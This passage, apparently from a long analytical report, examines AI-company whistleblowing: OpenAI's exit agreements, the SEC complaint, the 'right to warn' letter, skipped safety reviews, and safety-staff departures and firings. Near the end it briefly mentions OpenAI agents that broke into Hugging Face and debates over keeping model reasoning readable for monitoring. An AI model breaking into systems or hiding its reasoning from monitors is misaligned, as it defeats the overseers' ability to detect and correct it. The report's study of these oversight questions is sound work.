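His case is weaker evidence of a suppressed warning. He wrote at the time that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future but was not yet sure what he would want to say. He also noted that he still owed the company confidentiality under an agreement he signed when he joined. His refusal therefore preserved his right to give opinions about OpenAI, which he exercised in June by signing the "right to warn" letter, but it did not give him a right to publish internal facts.

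Not everyone who left OpenAI was bound by a non-disparagement agreement. Cullen O'Keefe, who moved to LawAI, stated that he had no such obligations. William Saunders, who had worked on the long-term safety team and resigned in February 2024, answered "no comment" when people asked him why he left. An agreement could explain that reply, but so could caution or a duty of confidentiality.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

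In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces investor protection laws, about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on 1 July with a letter to the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and reported on it on 13 July.

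Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained that the SEC rule behind the complaint prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, listed four alleged breaches. The firm said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also said that OpenAI required secrecy about unlawful agreements and made employees give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

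The alleged consent requirement is the most serious of these for AI safety, because it would have directly restricted employees' reports to the government, whereas the threat to equity applied to criticism in general. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because the firm kept the complaint's details confidential and the public description of the wording comes from lawyers arguing for their clients.

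In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), Kohn asked the SEC to investigate the agreements, along with any underlying misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing". He did not claim that a particular danger had gone unreported, and his wording leaves open whether any such misconduct occurred.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Kohn told the Post that the SEC had replied to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC does not appear to have announced any enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements since then. It often investigates in private and closes cases without comment, so the lack of an announcement does not show that it found the agreements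 lawful.

### The questions from Congress

Members of Congress raised the issue in July and August 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the clauses in a letter to Altman. They relied on Piper's description of a lifelong ban on criticism, so their letter adds political weight to her reporting but no independent evidence.

Five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked OpenAI in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) to give up any other means of penalising employees who raised concerns in public, such as barring them from tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July, pledging that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024), though he kept the exception for mutual ones (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, 2024).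 On tender offers, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. This did not answer the question, because a company can exclude someone from a sale without cancelling their equity.

On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many times employees had asked its permission to disclose information to federal authorities. He also asked for records of each request, including whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosure.

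Records of those requests could have provided evidence that the contracts do not. A refused request would show that an employee wanted to tell the government something and OpenAI stopped them. If there were no requests, the reason would be unclear, because employees might have had nothing to report or been afraid to ask. Grassley set a deadline of 15 August, but neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published an answer with these figures. In May 2025, he introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

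### What later court filings add

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its nonprofit mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court for permission to submit a brief in the case (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). In an accompanying declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements.

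According to Futurism, Markov was describing a staff meeting where Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents with Altman's signature. The declaration adds an account of what Altman told employees in private, which matches what he wrote in public, but no document showing what he knew. Markov worked for a competitor, although he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman.

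The judge refused to accept the brief. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her as saying that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. She did not rule on whether Markov's account was true.

When Altman testified in May 2026, Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had a history of deceiving people in business. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk's side spent much of its time on the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. That episode concerns his relations with directors and reveals little about what departing employees knew or withheld. The contracts Vox published remain the main documents on the exit agreements.

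### Agreements at other AI companies

The sponsors of SB 53 claimed that broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements were common among AI companies. There is much less public evidence for this than there is about OpenAI. In mid-2024, a critic of Anthropic alleged that the company had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. He relied on private information he could not share, and he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

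In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He acknowledged that some had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed, and wrote that Anthropic had begun removing the terms from its standard agreements. Anthropic was therefore a second developer publicly known to have got some departing employees to agree not to disparage it, though apparently by offering them new money rather than threatening equity they already owned.

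No published contract from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI appears to contain a threat like OpenAI's. That is weak evidence that their unpublished contracts don't contain one either. OpenAI used its provision for about five years before the public learned of it, partly because the people who signed had promised to keep it secret.

### Whether anyone withheld a catastrophic risk

The documents prove that OpenAI had a powerful means of discouraging criticism and pressed people to accept it. Proving that the agreements hid a catastrophic risk would also require identifying a former employee who knew of one, wanted to report it, and kept quiet because of the agreement. Neither Piper's reports nor the published parts of the SEC complaint identify such a person.

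In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, which provides a partial test of whether the clauses had kept them from describing a specific danger. If the clauses had been the main obstacle, former employees could then have begun to describe it. Their later statements are therefore better evidence of what the agreements had hidden than the agreements themselves. But even if no such danger came to light, the clauses might still have hidden one, because former employees still had a duty of confidentiality and some may have doubted that the company would keep its word.

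It is also unclear how far the threat affected people who still worked at OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* claims that many current employees did not know about the exit terms. If so, those terms could not have discouraged them from reporting a danger while they worked there. OpenAI's power to cancel the equity of people it dismissed could have, but only if employees had read the holding company's documents. The agreements are therefore better evidence about former employees than about current ones, who would be best placed to report a new risk because former employees' knowledge of the company's models soon goes out of date.

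### Whether the clauses could lawfully block a report to the government

OpenAI probably could not have enforced many of its agreements' apparent restrictions against someone who went to the authorities. Section 1102.5 already barred employers from blocking reports of suspected legal violations, and the SEC's rule did the same for reports of securities violations. Sophie Luskin, then the press contact for the whistleblowers' law firm, explained in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) that the federal protections override such clauses and also apply to privately held companies.

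Like Section 1102.5, the SEC's rule does not help an employee who reports a lawful danger. If OpenAI had decided in early 2024 to run fewer safety tests, and had told investors nothing false about it, an employee might have had no violation to report under either law. She would have had to rely on challenging the contract itself.

She might have had a good case. A commenter in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the agreement was completely unenforceable, with some caveats. Under general principles of contract law, a company cannot surprise someone with new terms, and must give something new in exchange for a new promise. OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they already had. Their employment contract did require them to sign a "general release", but most people would take that to mean giving up legal claims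 rather than promising lifelong silence.

OpenAI could have answered that employees accepted the 60-day condition when they accepted the units, so the company could still decide whether to let them keep the units. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law. No court appears to have ruled on the agreements, and the arbitration clause would have made a public ruling less likely.

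An unenforceable clause can still deter people. Suppose a good lawyer had told the researcher with $2 million in units that she had a 95% chance of winning a dispute with OpenAI. The 5% chance of losing would still be an expected loss of $100,000, before legal fees. OpenAI controlled the units and the tender offers, so it could have taken her units first and left her to try to get them back. Her only possible personal gain from speaking would have been an award if her report led to a successful SEC case, and OpenAI had allegedly required employees to give up any such award.

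A confidential report to a government agency would have been safer than public criticism, because the company might never have learned of it. However, if only a few people had worked on a safety test, the company might easily have identified who reported on it. An employee with seven days to read the exit papers might also not have known that she could report confidentially.

The SEC enforces its rule on the assumption that wording alone can deter whistleblowers. In 2015, it sanctioned the engineering company KBR for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to get approval before discussing them with outsiders. The SEC acknowledged in its order that it knew of no employee the requirement had stopped from contacting the agency.

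Even a clause that permits some contact with the government may break the rule. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2024 Mid-Year Update* (2024) describes a broker-dealer whose settlement agreements required confidentiality from clients but let them answer questions from the SEC. The SEC still brought a case because the agreements did not let clients contact it first. The broker-dealer, J.P. Morgan Securities, agreed in January 2024 to pay $18 million.

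## The "right to warn" letter and what insiders disclosed

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They described what kept insiders from speaking, but did not identify a particular danger that a company had hidden. Some signatories and several other insiders have made more specific claims to journalists, to Congress and in court.

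### The signatories and their claims

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two more former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

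The letter lists eleven OpenAI insiders. VentureBeat also counted eleven, but the New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted, mentioned nine. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, by Verma and Tiku in the Washington Post, included Anthropic among the signatories' employers, but the only link to Anthropic in the published list is Nanda's earlier job.

Kokotajlo told the Times that the current OpenAI employees withheld their names because they feared retaliation. That is believable, since the people with the most to lose stayed anonymous. But readers cannot tell whether the six anonymous signatories worked on safety or had seen anything alarming themselves.

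The signatories claimed that AI companies had a great deal of non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. They wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they protected reports of illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

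The last claim is right, as Section 1102.5 shows. OpenAI's exit agreements only partly support the claim about confidentiality, because they are best known for banning criticism. The claim about non-public information is almost certainly true of any company that tests its own products, but it doesn't show whether the information was alarming.

The signatories also wrote that some of them feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry". This is their hardest claim to assess because they did not name a case in that sentence.

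### The four requests

The signatories addressed companies rather than legislators, and asked them to make four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
- to give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
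- to support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

Three of the four requests would protect people who speak to the public. The other, for an anonymous process, is mainly about reports to people in authority, though the signatories wanted it to include an independent organisation as well as regulators.

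The request about confidential information goes furthest. The signatories accepted that employees should not release such information unnecessarily, and should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to keep "their freedom to report their concerns to the public". A company could fairly ask who decides whether a process has failed. An employee might sincerely believe it had failed because the board investigated her concern and rejected it. Publishing a confidential test result could also show malicious users what a model can do. A law that protects only reports to public authorities avoids these problems, but it leaves the employee no other protected way to raise the concern if the authority does nothing.

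In response, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Times that the company was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate is crucial". She said employees could already raise concerns, including through an anonymous integrity hotline. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'* reported that OpenAI agreed with what the signatories wanted from government. Held's statement to the Times neither accepted nor rejected the four requests. The hotline met a small part of one request, which was for a way to raise concerns with regulators and an outside body, with anonymity that employees could verify for themselves.

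### The GPT-4 test in India

Much of what the signatories told reporters was opinion. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027 at 50%. Those forecasts show how worried he was, but an outsider could have made them. An insider's factual claim is more useful as evidence, especially if the person saw the events, someone else has confirmed them, and they relate to a potential catastrophe.

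Kokotajlo told the Times that Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He also said that the board later learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

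Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said the company first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Some public evidence already supported the part of Kokotajlo's account about strange behaviour. On 23 November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the company's chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). The complaint did not show which model was responsible. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". In a separate statement that year, it wrote that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through the board's review. Both claims could be true even if Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users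 before the review.

The dispute remained unresolved for almost two years. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft confirmed after the New Yorker report that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing there. Hilton, another signatory of the letter, told the reporters that the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

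Kokotajlo was therefore right about the model, though he was repeating what colleagues had told him. Microsoft's admission strongly corroborates that point. The claim that the test bypassed the safety board depends on the New Yorker's interviews and documents. It is less clear who at OpenAI knew of the test. Madhyamam reports that the company's leadership was not informed, but also that OpenAI had advised against the test, so somebody there must have known that Microsoft was considering it.

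GPT-4's replies insulted some users in India but do not seem to have caused any worse harm. The episode matters for catastrophic risk because the two companies had set up a board to catch dangerous models before they reached the public, and one of the companies apparently bypassed it. The same failure could be disastrous with a later model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Weak security around OpenAI's models

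Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) contains the most specific claim about danger that any of the letter's signatories has put on record. He wrote that, for long periods, vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

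Saunders was describing systems he had worked with, and knowingly misleading Congress about a material fact is a crime. He did not say exactly when the vulnerabilities existed, how he learned of them or whether OpenAI had fixed them. GPT-4 existed by 2022 and he left in early 2024, so at least part of the period he described must have fallen between those dates. He expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving, but said that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

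Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, had worked on OpenAI's long-term safety team. He said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had written an internal memo criticising the company's defences against theft by foreign states. After a security incident he shared the memo with board members, and he said the company formally warned him for doing so. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner said that the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, and that the memo had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to it.

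Aschenbrenner knows what he wrote and what his managers told him, but he has an obvious interest in how people understand his dismissal. The memo does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't compare it with OpenAI's account. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board about the break-in, but not the public. The break-in confirms that OpenAI's security had failed at least once, but not the specific weakness that Saunders described, because the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

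Stolen model weights could contribute to a catastrophe, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards and use it without the developer's knowledge. Stealing GPT-4 probably would not have contributed to one, given its capabilities, but Saunders was more worried about its successors. His claim and Aschenbrenner's are more relevant to catastrophic risk than the test in India, but they have less corroboration.

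The rest of Saunders's testimony contained less inside information. He told senators that tests showed OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published this result itself, and it announced o1 seven months after he left. He also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", but gave no example. He asked for legal protection and a clear point of contact for whistleblowers, as well as mandatory transparency and third-party testing.

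Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified at the same hearing. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) focused on the gap between how people discussed AI inside the leading companies and how others discussed it in public. She was well placed to observe that gap, but a difference in how seriously people take AI does not reveal a concealed fact about the technology.

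### How long OpenAI tested its models

In the summer and autumn of 2024, people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o, which it released that May. The Washington Post's sources said that the company had squeezed the tests into one week and that employees had protested, according to Futurism. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." Fortune (2024) later reported, also from unnamed sources, that the tests had taken nine days.

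Held told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, but another company representative, whom the newspaper did not name, acknowledged that the review had been compressed. The short schedule is thus well established, but whether it did any harm is disputed.

The practice seems to have continued. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. "It's reckless," one current tester told the Financial Times. The tester was describing their own work, so this account is more direct than Kokotajlo's of the test in India, but readers have to trust the newspaper about who the tester was.

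A company might shorten its tests because it has automated them, because a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one, or because it wants to meet a launch date. An official couldn't tell which from the number of days alone. To judge whether the tests of GPT-4o were adequate, the official would need to know which ones the staff had planned, which they finished and what they found. The sources' accounts reveal a weakness in how OpenAI looked for catastrophic risks, but the sources did not disclose these details, and none of them claimed that GPT-4o had a dangerous ability that the tests missed.

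### What OpenAI's executives told the board

Directors are supposed to oversee a company's executives, and OpenAI's nonprofit board also had to keep the company to its mission. If executives kept information from the board, an employee who reported a danger internally might have had nobody independent to rely on.

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI's new board chair, Bret Taylor, responded that an outside law firm had reviewed the board's decision to remove Altman and concluded that product safety concerns were not the reason for it. That conclusion about the board's reasons did not establish that Altman had told directors everything they needed to know.

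At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, other insiders supported parts of Toner's account under oath. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But she took part in the events she described, and her account matches one that Toner gave two years earlier.

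Tasha McCauley, who served on the board from 2018 to 2023, said in a video deposition that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed lies and resistance to oversight among their concerns, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). McCauley had dealt with Altman herself as a director, but in her reported testimony she described a pattern of conduct more than particular facts about safety.

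Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most serious evidence about safety. She testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which drew on coverage of the deposition.

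Murati testified under penalty of perjury about a statement Altman made to her personally. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to damage him. But she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify removing him. Her answer means that one of OpenAI's most senior executives believed its chief executive had misled her about a safety check. It does not prove that the model was released without a review, or that it was dangerous.

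Musk's lawyer made a related allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer, and he was asked to assume that the allegation was true, so his opinion is not further evidence for it.

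The jury found for OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Jurors could reject Musk's claims about the company's charitable purpose without deciding that Murati, McCauley or Zilis had testified falsely.

Some of the sworn testimony confirmed what was already public. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told the court that the company dissolved the team in 2024. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had publicly announced the closure at the time. Campbell added her judgment that OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without such work.

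These accounts are not fully independent of one another. Toner and McCauley served on the same board and voted together to remove Altman. Campbell was also one of twelve former employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, who tried to file a brief in Musk's case in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Compilations such as the "OpenAI Files", described in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), make the accounts easier to find, but a claim repeated in several collections still has only its original source.

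### Whether the lack of a hidden danger counts against the letter

On the day the letter appeared, Platformer wrote that anyone looking for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. The only specific complaint it found in the Times report was about the test in India, which Microsoft denied. But it acknowledged that the signatories might have been vague because their agreements forbade them to say more.

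The reply is reasonable but can't establish that the signatories knew of a hidden danger. Suppose a reader put the chance that some signatory knew of a serious undisclosed danger at 20%. If confidentiality agreements would have kept that person quiet nine times out of ten, a letter that mentions no such danger should lower the estimate only slightly, to about 18%. If the agreements would have worked only half the time, the estimate should fall to about 11%. Stronger restrictions make silence less informative, but they never make it a reason to raise the estimate.

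The agreements do not explain everything the letter left out. Platformer complained that people who sign such letters rarely explain what safe development would look like in practice. The signatories could have explained this without revealing confidential information.

The Musk trial offers a better test, because a private confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from answering questions in court. In their testimony there and elsewhere, insiders described skipped reviews, short tests, poor security and executives who misled colleagues. Nobody said that a developer had hidden its knowledge that a model could cause a catastrophe. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that OpenAI was concealing such a danger in 2023 or 2024. The lawyers were asking about the company's charitable mission and Altman's honesty, and had little reason to ask about the results of dangerous-capability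 tests. An employee might also have reported a danger confidentially to a government agency, which would leave no public trace.

The models of that period may not have been capable enough for companies to have much to hide. If so, the lack of a revelation is weak evidence about whether an employee could safely report a danger from a more capable model. The signatories' argument for protection required only that employees had information about risk that outsiders needed and that they could not safely share, not that companies were concealing a catastrophe.

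The test in India supports that argument better than anything in the letter. Kokotajlo correctly told the public that a safety process had failed, and Microsoft denied it. He had heard the story second-hand and produced no documents, so journalists had little reason to believe him over Microsoft, and Platformer treated the denial as a weakness in his case. Employees who knew more might have settled the question in 2024 by showing records of the test to someone with the power to investigate. Instead, Microsoft admitted which model it had used only 22 months later, after an investigation based on more than 100 interviews.

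## Departures of safety staff

Most of the insiders who described OpenAI's failings had already left the company, and many people treat such departures themselves as a warning. Before a hearing in October 2026, Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council, said that whistleblowers "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The best-known whistleblowers on her witness list had all resigned from AI companies and publicly explained why. Whether their resignations suggest a company was hiding a danger depends on the reasons they gave and how many people would have left anyway.

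### OpenAI in 2024

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April, the same month the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. These exits drew little attention until 14 May, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, announced that he was leaving after almost a decade. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned". Sutskever and Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than humans.

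Sutskever made no complaint about safety when he left, and Nolan (2025) noted eight months later that he had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach. Leike gave his reasons for leaving on 17 May. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into broader research, according to Goldman (2024).

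Over the following months, eight more people who had worked on long-term safety left: the co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 remained. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

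Kokotajlo's estimate is the only public count, and it comes from a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI praised its safety record but gave no other number. Later writers sometimes inflated the figure. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, for example, changed "nearly half" to "more than half". Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and that he could not speak for everyone who had left.

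He said that employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. He did not name a paper that the company had blocked.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Fortune reported that OpenAI closed the team and moved most of its staff to other teams. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, left late in 2024. He announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble.

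### The promise of 20% of computing power

Leike's reasons for resigning also included a shortage of computing power, according to BTW Media. When OpenAI created the Superalignment team, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's problem over the next four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test models, so the promise largely determined which experiments the team could run.

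A week after the resignations, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received what it was promised, citing unnamed people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary, these sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that its share never came close to 20%. In April 2026, the New Yorker put the share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

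OpenAI's promise might have meant a fifth of its processors from the first day, or a total to be reached over four years. If it meant the second, OpenAI could argue that it had not yet broken the promise, because the team lasted only ten months. But a company that planned to provide most of the computing power later would have had little reason to refuse requests so often. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own figures.

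This is one of the better-supported grievances among the departures, because two news organisations reported the shortfall two years apart and Leike complained about it publicly. Anyone who had read only OpenAI's announcement would have greatly overestimated its investment in this research. But the research was meant to prepare for future systems, and a company can underfund such work without hiding a danger in its existing models.

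### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left, saying the world was in "peril". In July Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's agreement with the Pentagon, which he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reported that he had first won the support of more than 250 employees for a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google replied that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

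Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. In posts on X that more than 100 million people saw overnight, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026)). Coxon was not a safety researcher and was warning about work he had done himself. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge and abilities.

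Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he left, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving up that equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence of what he had seen. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, as the pressure grew.

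Coxon was alarmed partly by a report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published in August on its investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Coxon called the report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's view. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's reply is more informative than the resignation because a senior employee was conceding a weakness in his own field. It also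 means that Anthropic employees did not have to leave to say something this damaging in September 2026.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers. Tomek Korbak worked on safety, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*).

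Their dispute with the company concerned "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many current models produce before they answer. People can read this reasoning for signs that a model is planning something it should not do. Over the summer, Balesni and several colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models that reason without producing a readable record. He said he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive and had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Korbak had objected inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access for its investigation.

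On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt. A week later the company fired all three.

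OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". They denied sharing confidential information with outsiders and said they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denied leaking any confidential information to The Information. Wang said the company told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she said was a mistake she reported immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman then said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its case against her unclear.

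All three had raised safety concerns before OpenAI fired them. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a leak investigation that began with the people who talked most to outside researchers. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had therefore tolerated open criticism a few weeks before the firings. It may have been less tolerant of contact with outside evaluators, which could expose more than a social media post would.

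The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). They have an interest in saying so, but OpenAI did not explain publicly what information they had mishandled, so employees would have reason to be cautious whichever side is right.

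### Testimony to the New York City Council

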